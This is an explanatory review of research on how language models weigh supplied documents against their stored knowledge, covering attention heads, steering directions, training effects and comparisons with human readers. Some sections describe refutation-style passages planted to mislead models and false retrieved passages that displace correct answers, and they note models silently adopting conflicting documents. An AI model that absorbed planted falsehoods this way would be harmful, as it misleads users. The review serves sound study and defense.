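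- **Length and detail.** The report is either one sentence or a full article that mentions many other events from after the cutoff.
- **Reasoning.** The model either answers at once or reasons first.
- **Source.** The user pastes the report in, or the model's search tool finds it.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that coherent passages persuade models more than single sentences do. But if models reject true news because it implies a changed world, they should resist the full articles more than single sentences. If reasoning improves a model's judgment, the model should accept fewer of the invented reports without rejecting more of the true ones. If reasoning just makes the model suspicious, it should accept fewer of both.

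The researchers should word each question in several ways, always making clear that the user wants to know what is true. They would also need a large sample of real searches to find out how often retrieved documents are wrong. Without that figure, they could measure the rate of each error but couldn't tell which one users encounter more often.

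## How a model settles the conflict internally, and whether it can be adjusted

Changing the instructions was enough to make GPT-5.5 reject a false sentence it had been repeating. Deference to documents might therefore be a single setting inside the model, which a developer could adjust to favor documents in a contract-review tool and memory in a web search. But rewording a question can also reverse a model's answer, so deference might instead be a collection of separate habits that can't be adjusted together. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers have altered the internal workings of open models and observed how the answers change.

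### Two routes to an answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. It keeps a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and every layer adds an adjustment to those numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the last word or fragment into a score for every possible next word.

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, followed by a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each position separately. A head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight and brings over more information from those with higher weights. Researchers have traced much of a model's factual memory to the feed-forward networks, although heads help to retrieve it.

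The false statement about Poland shows how these parts can produce two different answers. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", which has to be completed with the name of a city.

A model can get its answer by copying from the document. Some attention heads find an earlier place in the text where similar words appeared and copy what came next. If the document says "The capital of Poland is London" and the model later has to complete "The capital of Poland is", these heads raise the score of "London".

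The other route is recall. The word "Poland" activates facts stored in the weights, and later heads carry information about the country to the end of the prompt, where it raises the score of "Warsaw". *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traced part of this route in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found two heads that carried the country's name to the final position. Only one of them could also turn a country into its capital. The other was active in many tasks, including some in which the answer came only from the context.

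The model adds the scores from both routes. Suppose copying gives "London" a score of 3.0 and recall gives "Warsaw" 2.5. If these were the only options, London would have a probability of 62 percent. If recall were slightly stronger and gave Warsaw more than 3.0, Warsaw would become the more likely answer.

Fouilhé and colleagues converted the numbers after each layer into scores for the two answers, as if the model had stopped there. In every model family they tested, the two scores clearly separated only in the second half of the layers.

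### Switching heads up and down

If some attention heads only copied from the document and others only recalled what the model had learned, a developer could control deference to the document by strengthening one group. Early results suggested that heads might divide this way. Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, raised the score of the remembered capital relative to the false one. They picked out a "memory head" and an "in-context head", then multiplied the output of each of these two by various numbers to see how the model's answers changed.

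Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7, so that it lowered the scores it normally raised, increased the share of answers naming the false capital from 26 to 86 percent across almost 63,000 prompts. The share naming the true capital fell from 43 to 4 percent. Strengthening the memory head had a smaller effect, raising true answers only to 50 percent.

Yu and colleagues found that many of the words the memory head promoted were geographical. When they tried the same adjustment on other kinds of facts, such as which company developed the Apple A5 chip, both remembered and false answers became less common, and more of the replies were neither. The head apparently helped to recall places, so weakening it did not make the model trust documents in general.

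In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) identified groups of memory heads and context heads in models' later layers. By switching off one group or the other, they could push models toward either memory or context. They warned that these heads might also have other functions.

### Why the same head can change sides

A more serious problem is that a head's effect can reverse when the conflict changes only slightly, as Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. They tested Google's small Gemma 2B model with either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph making the same false claim. Switching off any of the four most influential heads made the false answer more likely with the single sentence, but switching off two of them made it less likely with the paragraph. For one of those two, the probability of the false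 answer rose by 13 percentage points with the sentence and fell by 17 with the paragraph.

The effects of switching off several heads also don't add up. With the paragraph in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of 3 percent. Switching off the head with the largest effect raised it to 12 percent, and switching off three raised it to 24. But switching off ten raised it to only 14 percent, even though switching off each of the ten alone had raised it. Each layer works on what earlier layers produce, so changing one head changes what later heads receive.

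To explain how training could produce such heads, Li and colleagues analyzed a simplified model with two layers and one head in each. It had to learn two tasks, recalling facts and copying a word from earlier in the text. They showed that training can teach both tasks to the same head in the second layer. When a prompt triggers both, the model gives the remembered answer if

e^C₂ × C₄ > e^C₁ × C₃.

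C₁ is how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy, and C₂ is how strongly it attends to the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ are how strongly it then raises the scores of the copied word and the remembered answer, respectively.

Suppose C₁ and C₂ are both 2, C₃ is 1 and C₄ is 1.5. The left side is 11.1 and the right side is 7.4, so the model answers from memory. If a change in the prompt raises C₁ to 2.5 while the weights stay the same, the right side becomes 12.2 and the model copies from the document.

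This also explains why removing heads can backfire. The head in the first layer marks the word to be copied. Without it, the head in the second layer can no longer find that word and only recalls facts. If a researcher labels both as context heads and removes them together, the model therefore loses a head that would have helped it recall facts.

Li and colleagues got better results with a method that runs the model twice. They used four example facts to choose a handful of heads that helped with every type of conflict. The first run records the output of these heads, and the second adds a scaled copy back in. When given false paragraphs, Gemma 2B gave the true answer 0.2 percent of the time on average. Telling it to use its memory raised this to 10.5 percent, and the two-run method raised it to 73.4 percent. The method could also make the model rely more on documents, and did so more effectively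 than context-aware decoding. So some heads do have consistent effects, but a test with only one type of conflict can't identify them.

### A "knob" for following instructions

Other researchers have looked for a direction instead of a head. The list of numbers at one position can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers, so a single direction can reflect the combined effect of many heads and feed-forward layers.

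In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions either to ignore the context or to answer only from it. They compared the model's internal activations on prompts that were identical apart from the instruction. Layers 12 to 16 processed the instruction, and the answer appeared at around layer 24. The model seemed to encode which source to use before it retrieved the answer.

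At layer 16, they found a single direction that captured this choice. To control the model, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along that direction themselves:

new state = old state − (u · old state) u + c u

Here u is the direction, with length 1, and u · old state measures how far the model's current state lies along it. The formula replaces that amount with c, which was 6 to make the model follow the context and −6 to make it follow memory.

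Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave the context's answer at one setting and the remembered answer at the other. Adjusting the direction achieved this for 83 percent of questions in the trained model, compared with 95 percent when that model received written instructions. The same direction also worked for 73 percent of questions in the version of the model without the special training. They found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

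The knob worked best when the model could copy its answer from the context. It worked less well on arithmetic problems where the context changed one step, for instance by stating that 5 + 1 = 8, and the model had to work out the rest.

### A direction learned from conflicts

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction without special training or instructions. They started with questions that a model answered correctly across several wordings but got wrong when a false passage came first. They ran each question with and without the passage and averaged the model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt. Then they picked a layer where the two averages differed most in direction.

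The steering direction is the average without the passage minus the average with it. To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of this direction at that one layer:

new state = old state + a × (average without passage − average with passage)

A positive value of a should push the model toward memory, and a negative value toward the document. The table shows the results on passages altered by entity substitution, as percentages of all replies. Some replies gave both answers or neither, so the figures for memory and document don't add up to 100.

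| | Memory's answer, unsteered | Memory's answer, steered to memory | Document's answer, unsteered | Document's answer, steered to document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 33.7 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 46.5 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 32.8 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 42.2 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 60.2 |

Directions from a random split of the data had almost no effect, so the gains didn't come merely from disturbing the model. Four larger models showed broadly the same pattern. Lou and colleagues also tried Minder and colleagues' knob on these passages. It moved Gemma's answers toward memory 58.6 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent for the new direction. The two were close for Llama and Qwen.

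The two methods may not have found the same thing. Minder and colleagues derive their direction from the difference between two instructions, at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, while Lou and colleagues derive theirs from the presence of a conflicting passage, at layer 10 of the same model.

Much of what the researchers found seems to represent whether there is a passage at all, rather than whether it conflicts with the model's memory. Lou and colleagues also calculated directions using passages that agreed with the model's memory or had nothing to do with the question, and these pointed much the same way as the original direction. On one set of false passages, the original direction raised the share of remembered answers from 16 to 87 percent, and the direction from irrelevant passages raised it to 74 percent.

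Turning the setting halfway didn't make the models weigh the evidence, either. Asked who overthrew the Mongols and founded the Ming dynasty, Gemma first gave the false passage's answer, Cliff Williams. With strong steering toward memory, it correctly answered Zhu Yuanzhang. With intermediate steering, it wrote "Cliff Williams (Zhu Yuanzhang)". In other cases, no setting worked. One model kept answering that Ukraine borders Belarus and Romania, however strongly the researchers steered it toward a passage that said Kentucky.

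### How far the direction carries over

A single setting should also work on kinds of conflict that weren't used to find it, and Lou and colleagues' direction often did. A direction learned from one-sentence conflicts also worked on coherent paragraphs, even though switching from sentences to paragraphs had reversed the effects of individual heads. Directions learned from one kind of fact, such as a person's religion, worked to some extent on others, such as a product's manufacturer.

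In one test, a model is told to complete the proverb "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy", but models tend to write the familiar ending. Using the direction to steer Llama toward the context raised the share of replies with the requested word from 30 to 53 percent.

But the effect varied widely. When Lou and colleagues applied Llama's direction from the altered passages to two other datasets, remembered answers rose from 16 to 84 percent on one and only from 36 to 39 percent on the other. On that second dataset, Gemma's own direction raised remembered answers from 48 to 77 percent.

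They also tried steering on longer tasks, such as answering from search results, remembering old conversations and following detailed instructions. Most of the gains were small. For Llama, accuracy on questions about past conversations rose from 43.2 to 45.4 percent on one test, and compliance with instructions rose from 33.6 to 35.0 percent on another.

Llama's largest gain, from 62 to 82 percent, came from a test that rewards over-deference by supplying false passages and counting a reply as correct if it repeats them. In one example, steering changed Llama's answer about the winner of the 2020 US presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, which counted as an improvement. The paper defines positive settings as favoring memory but lists positive settings for its examples from these tasks, so it is hard to be sure which way the researchers were steering the model.

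### What steering costs

Steering also caused errors where there was no conflict. Lou and colleagues took questions that a model always got right and asked them without a conflicting passage. Steering toward documents lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and steering toward memory lowered it by 2 to 19 points. If steering toward memory only made the model rely more on its memory, it shouldn't have lowered accuracy on these questions.

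Some steered replies were unusable. On one set of false passages, Llama produced 1,047 valid replies without steering and 749 at the chosen steering strength. The share of valid replies that gave the remembered answer rose from 47 to 72 percent, but the number rose only from about 489 to 542. On two other datasets, the number of remembered answers fell slightly even though their share rose. On a fourth, the number rose substantially, from about 270 to more than 1,400.

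Lou and colleagues describe their direction as "a useful control axis rather than a complete mechanism", which seems right. One adjustment can shift answers about many subjects, so deference on those subjects is at least partly connected. But the adjustment also affects other things, and its strength depends on the model and the question. *Where Knowledge Collides* is consistent with this. In models trained on contradictory facts, it found no universal heads for settling conflicts, and it suggests that separate circuits hold the competing facts.

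### How training sets the default

Without steering, a model's balance between context and memory comes from its training. Developers turn a raw model into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of requests and good responses. Many of these requests include a text, so one might expect instruction tuning to make a model rely more on its context.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that instruction tuning increased models' reliance on context only at first. As tuning continued, this reliance fell, even when the context contradicted what the models knew. The researchers saw this in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models tuned on several widely used datasets.

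A model can answer some training examples without reading the passage, because its memory gives the same answer. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) explains that when a large share of the examples are like this, training mainly strengthens the model's memory.

This may also explain the early rise. At the start, the model does worst on examples it can answer only from the text, so those change its weights the most. Once it has learned to read the text, the examples with familiar answers have more influence. Goyal and colleagues tried remedies based on their analysis, but the gains were limited.

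*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that requests that depend on a supplied text were rare in three instruction-tuning datasets. It also found that models became worse at using such texts when the prompt had the usual chat format, which labels the user's and assistant's turns. The models had apparently learned to give less weight to the user's turns, which is where people put their documents. The researchers then added a special marker to training examples that depended on a supplied text. After this training, developers could make the model pay more attention to the context by including the marker in a prompt.

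Training a model to follow documents more closely can damage other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) trained Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a text. The model became more faithful to the text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 38 percent. Shorter replies were only part of the reason, because scores also fell among replies of similar length.

Assistant training had opposite effects on Qwen3 and Ministral 3's instruction-following models. In the Ministral models trained to reason, Fouilhé and colleagues found that it lowered reliance on memory by 5 points on average. The examples developers choose seem to matter more than whether they train an assistant at all.

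### What a single setting can achieve

An adjustable setting is most useful when someone already knows which source should win. Minder and colleagues give the example of a user who uploads an opinion article and asks for its main argument, then for criticisms of it. A developer could turn the setting toward the document for the first request and toward memory for the second. This requires access to the model's internal numbers, so outside developers can do it only with open models. With a model as responsive as GPT-5.5, a written instruction may work just as well.

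When the user wants to know what is true, a single setting helps much less. In the earlier example, out of 100 questions, only the document was right on 27 and only memory on 7. Suppose a setting makes the model follow the document in a fraction f of these cases, whether or not the document is right. The number of errors is then

27 × (1 − f) + 7 × f = 27 − 20f.

Always following memory gives 27 errors, always following the document gives 7, and a setting halfway between gives 17. If over-deference did ten times as much harm as under-deference, always following memory would be best. In both cases, the best setting is at one end, and moving toward it reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

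The model can do better only if it follows true documents more often than false ones. If it followed 95 percent of the true documents and 30 percent of the false ones, it would make between three and four errors, about half as many as the best fixed setting. To do this, it needs some sign of which documents are true, such as the source's track record or its own confidence in what it remembers.

A real setting is less crude than this calculation assumes, because it should change the closest decisions first. That helps if those are the ones that need changing. In Lou and colleagues' tests, steering Llama toward memory had its largest effect on the hardest questions, where remembered answers rose from 12 to 50 percent, compared with a rise from 43 to 62 percent on the easiest. Llama's memory held the correct answers to all these questions, so the steering improved its answers. In ordinary use,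 though, a model's memory is most likely to be wrong on hard questions.

Training can teach a model to tell some good passages from bad ones. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of true and false passages and to strengthen its use of memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for different mixtures.

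| | With true passages | With false passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 65.7 | 13.5 |
| **Trained with 1 percent false** | 72.1 | 17.3 |
| **Trained with 25 percent false** | 73.8 | 29.3 |
| **Trained with 50 percent false** | 75.1 | 43.9 |

Training on more false passages improved the model's accuracy with both true and false ones. If it had learned only that passages are often wrong, it should have rejected more of the true ones. Still, it needed many false passages to become much better at resisting them, and even then it got more than half of the questions with false passages wrong. The false passages in training and testing were also of the same artificial kind, so the model may have learned to recognize how they were made, which wouldn't help it with a carefully written hoax.

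## How far models fail as human readers do

Teachers and psychologists have spent decades testing ways to help people read texts that contradict their beliefs. Developers could borrow those methods if models make similar mistakes for similar reasons. Several research groups have tested whether they do by giving models the kinds of problems psychologists give people.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

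Readers sometimes have to judge what follows from a text separately from what is true. Psychologists study this with short arguments. One has the premises that all students read and that some readers write essays, and the conclusion that some students write essays. The argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might not be students. People often accept it anyway, since they know that students write essays. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form with the conclusion that some students are professors. This is called belief bias. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time.

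In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found the same bias in language models. They later gave 625 people the same problems. People and models both tended to label an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Arguments that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models. Worked examples made the models slightly more accurate but did not remove the bias.

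Belief mattered much less when the reasoning was easy. People and models usually completed "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" with "seas are smaller than puddles" rather than the true statement that seas are bigger. So both can reason from a false premise, at least in simple cases.

Models and people can make similar mistakes for different reasons. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied the bias from human writing or developed it because most of the text they learn to predict is believable. In either case, researchers would have to test a remedy on models before relying on it.

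*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) repeats the test on ten newer open models. The table shows the percentage of arguments that two of these models judged correctly, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, no reasoning | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
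| **Valid, true conclusion** | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| **Valid, false conclusion** | 61 | 93 | 61 | 93 |
| **Invalid, true conclusion** | 68 | 87 | 91 | 99 |
| **Invalid, false conclusion** | 98 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Reasoning removed most of the bias in Qwen2.5-32B and nearly all of it in Qwen3-14B. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause of the bias, which is that the models' internal directions for "valid" and "true" point much the same way. Adding the "true" direction could make a model call an invalid argument valid.

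*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments and reported that 12 were biased, with an average bias of 10.8 points across all 14. This average is unreliable because most of the conclusions the paper counted as unbelievable were nonsense, such as "some zimons are not glorps", and many of those arguments were invalid. By the paper's counts, a model that called every argument invalid would show a bias of 52 points without using any beliefs. One reasoning model, Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, showed a bias of 28 points, but it rejected more than half of the valid arguments, and rejecting that many would by itself produce a gap of about 30. The most accurate models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, judged at least 99 percent of the arguments correctly, which leaves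 little room for bias.

Reasoning doesn't always help this much. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were told to ignore plausibility and reasoned step by step, but still justified the believable answer. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), models predicted the effects of policies. Reasoning multiplied their odds of being right by about 17, but only by about 5 when the right answer was counter-intuitive. One case came from an experiment in which parents picked their children up later after a daycare introduced fines for lateness. Only 39 percent of answers to that case were correct.

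A more drastic remedy is to remove the subject matter from the argument. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition, with 960 arguments, that rewarded accuracy and penalized belief bias. One entry, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), rewrote each argument in a standard logical form and had an ordinary program check it. This eliminated the bias in judgments of whether English arguments were valid. It wouldn't help with a question about a drug dose, though, because the reader needs the subject matter.

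Models trained to reason can also become less like people. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave four of them odd arguments, including one that starts from the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 and concludes that "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside." Textbook logic counts this as valid because the "if" part is false, but most people reject it. The reasoning models almost always accepted it. When they were told to use common sense, their answers on such problems moved only part of the way toward everyday judgment.

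### Reading what might have been

Belief bias concerns what follows from a text. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) tested whether models understand the text itself. They wrote 50 simple statements in three versions. One agreed with what the models knew ("Bigos is a stew"), one contradicted it ("Bigos is a cake"), and one was about something imaginary ("Zorg is a stew"). They then reworded each statement with a negation, "it is unlikely that", "might have" or one of two kinds of "if".

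Each model had to answer a question from the statement alone, or reply "None" if the statement didn't contain the answer. Llama 2, Mixtral, and GPT-4 with one of its two prompts did about equally well on all three versions of the plain statements. GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 with its other prompt, scored below 70 out of 100 on plain statements that contradicted what they knew. Most of the errors on those statements were refusals to answer.

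All the models did much worse on texts that used "might" or "if". For example, one text said that an invented people, the Zogloxians, would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. When asked what the Zogloxians fought for, a model would answer "women's rights", although the text doesn't say they fought for anything. The mistake can't come from memory, because the Zogloxians are imaginary.

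In statements about something real, models were more likely to overlook an "if" or a "might" when the rest of the sentence matched their prior knowledge. When the rest contradicted that knowledge, most models answered "None" more often, which was correct but often for the wrong reason. Telling models to ignore their prior knowledge helped, and for most of them, asking afterward whether the text really supported the answer helped more, but neither removed the problem.

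People learn to talk about imagined situations early in childhood, so this looks like a real difference between models and human readers. But Basmov and colleagues didn't test people on the same questions, and the models they tested are now old. Two newer studies examine parts of the same problem.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied questions like the school exercise about Paris. One of their examples is "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France but still use its knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

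The main test used yes-or-no questions about causes. GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5 got at least 90 percent right when the premise agreed with what they knew, but only about 50 percent, no better than guessing, when the premise contradicted it. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples barely helped. The wording of some questions may partly explain the low scores. In one, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the model has to say whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The expected answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts, but a careful reader could object that so much rain would still kill the cacti.

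In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) extended tests with imaginary subjects to longer texts and newer models. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and made copies that replaced the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones without changing the reasoning needed to answer. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, lost 7.8 points. The gap remained when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer.

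Remembered answers accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of the models' mistakes on the invented texts. Models seem to reason more easily about texts on familiar subjects, much as knowing some physics helps a student with a physics text. So when a model misses the answer in a test with an altered passage, it may be struggling with unfamiliar material rather than relying on what it remembers.

Several models did worst when about half of the names and numbers in a text were invented, and improved when all of them were. A text that mixes familiar and invented details is apparently harder to follow than one in which they are all invented.

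### Failures and remedies side by side

The table compares these results, and those from earlier sections, with the research on human readers.

| | Human readers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge overrides the text** | Readers with misconceptions draw wrong inferences from correct texts. Refutation texts help. | Models overlook an "if" or "might" when the rest of the sentence matches their memory. Instructions to use only the text help. |
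| **False text is absorbed** | People repeat errors from stories, even about facts they knew. Marking errors while reading helps. | Models drop correct answers for false ones in search results. Reasoning first helps. |
| **Refutation** | Naming a misconception and explaining why it is wrong helps to correct it. | Naming a correct answer and explaining it away can displace it. Checking against memory protects some models. |
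| **Goals and instructions** | A reader's goal has little effect on how they check a text. | Instructions can reverse which source a model follows, but some models still can't ignore a plausible passage. |
| **Recalling prior knowledge first** | It hurt children reading a true text and didn't protect adults from false ones. | It makes most models more resistant to a false sentence. |

Instructions affect models much more than people. In one part of *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models told to follow a document did so 95 to 99 percent of the time. No comparable instruction makes people stop checking what they read. But models follow a document more easily than they ignore one. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 usually failed when it had to ignore a plausible passage and answer from memory.

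Recalling prior knowledge had opposite effects on people and models, perhaps because a model that answers a question before reading a document still has its answer in the conversation and can compare it with the document. The children who recalled their ideas about sunlight had no such record, and nobody asked them to make a comparison. Recall could also make a model reject true documents, but a method that began with recall raised GPT-4o's overall score in Huang and colleagues' tests, where half of the documents were true.

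### The same form corrects and misleads

A refutation text about the seasons might read: "Many people think summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun. In fact, the earth is farthest from the sun in July. Summer comes when your half of the earth tilts toward the sun."

Someone could write the reverse: "Many people think the earth's tilt causes the seasons. In fact, the tilt is too small to matter. Summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun." This is wrong but has the same form, so a reader who knows no astronomy couldn't tell from the form which text to believe.

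The passages in Zhurekbay and colleagues' attack have the same general form as the second text. Earlier attacks mostly left out the correct answer, presumably because their designers feared reminding the model of it. Research on human readers suggests naming it, because refutation texts work partly by bringing the old and new ideas to mind together. When Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the parts of their passages separately, the denial of the correct answer had the most influence.

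The two-step account of validation suggests why refutations are persuasive. Readers often notice a conflict without resolving it. A refutation points out the conflict and resolves it by giving readers a reason to drop the old belief and a new belief to replace it, neither of which has to be true. Most studies of refutation texts used accurate ones, so they don't show how well false ones persuade people. But the experiment with fictitious firefighters showed that explanations can strengthen false beliefs in people too.

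The comparison with human readers has limits. Researchers often test people after they have put the text away, and look for a lasting change in their beliefs. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested models with the passage still in their context and counted any reply containing the false answer. Stronger models were also less affected by the denials.

Developers can't rely on some simple defenses, because fact checks and attacks can take the same form. A filter that removed every passage naming and denying a common belief would also remove fact checks, which have to name the claims they correct. Several chatbots gave correct answers only after Full Fact published such articles. Telling a model to trust corrections would be just as risky, since an attacker could present any falsehood as one. The model has to check the explanation. In the example about the seasons, it could check whether distance from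 the sun can explain why Australia has summer in January, when Europe has winter.

### What changes when the reader is a model

In many of the human experiments, people answered from memory after reading. A model still has the whole text in view when it answers, so findings about what people forget don't directly apply to models. A developer can also ask the model to copy out the relevant sentence before answering. In Sun and colleagues' tests, conflict between the text and the model's memory barely affected this kind of copying. But models can still misunderstand text they have in view. In Basmov and colleagues' tests, they overlooked the word "might" in statements only a sentence long.

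Reading also leaves a model's weights unchanged. Someone who picks up an error from a story may repeat it days later, but a model that believed a hoax in one conversation won't carry it into the next unless the system has saved the claim as a note. Similarly, a refutation can fix a model's mistake for one user, but the next user will get the same mistake unless the system supplies the refutation again or the developer retrains the model. We can therefore infer little about models from research on how long errors and corrections last in people.

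Models also face authors who write to mislead them. Propagandists target people too, but a passage planted to answer one common question can reach every user whose search retrieves it. The stories and textbooks in the human experiments weren't designed to get past a particular reader's defenses, so the success rates in those experiments are a poor guide to how well a remedy would work against an attacker who knows about it.

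### Findings that still apply

People and models can both understand a text without believing it. A wrong answer about a passage can come from misreading it or from rejecting it, and the remedies differ. Passages about imaginary subjects, such as the Zogloxians, help researchers tell these errors apart because a model has no prior beliefs about such subjects that could conflict with the text.

Detecting a conflict and resolving it are also separate steps in models. In tests by Luo and colleagues, models most often followed the conflicting document without mentioning a conflict, which the researchers call "silent adoption". Every model was much more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged a conflict. This resembles the finding that people rely less on misinformation if they have to mark errors as they read. The models' results don't prove that flagging a conflict protects a model, because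 an implausible claim could cause both the flag and the rejection. A developer could test this by requiring models to list conflicts before answering, using both true and false documents.

Plausibility also affects both models and people. Sun and colleagues based their definition of a plausible contradiction partly on research into how students change their minds, which holds that a new idea has to be understandable, coherent, fairly simple and a workable solution. Plausible passages that contradicted GPT-5.2's beliefs, which weren't necessarily wrong, led it to depart from them far more often than absurd passages did. Similarly, people pick up more errors from realistic stories than from fantasy. In Luo and colleagues' tests, documents about psychology misled models the most and drew the fewest warnings. A person checking the model's work could easily miss the same errors, because they would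 seem plausible to that person too.
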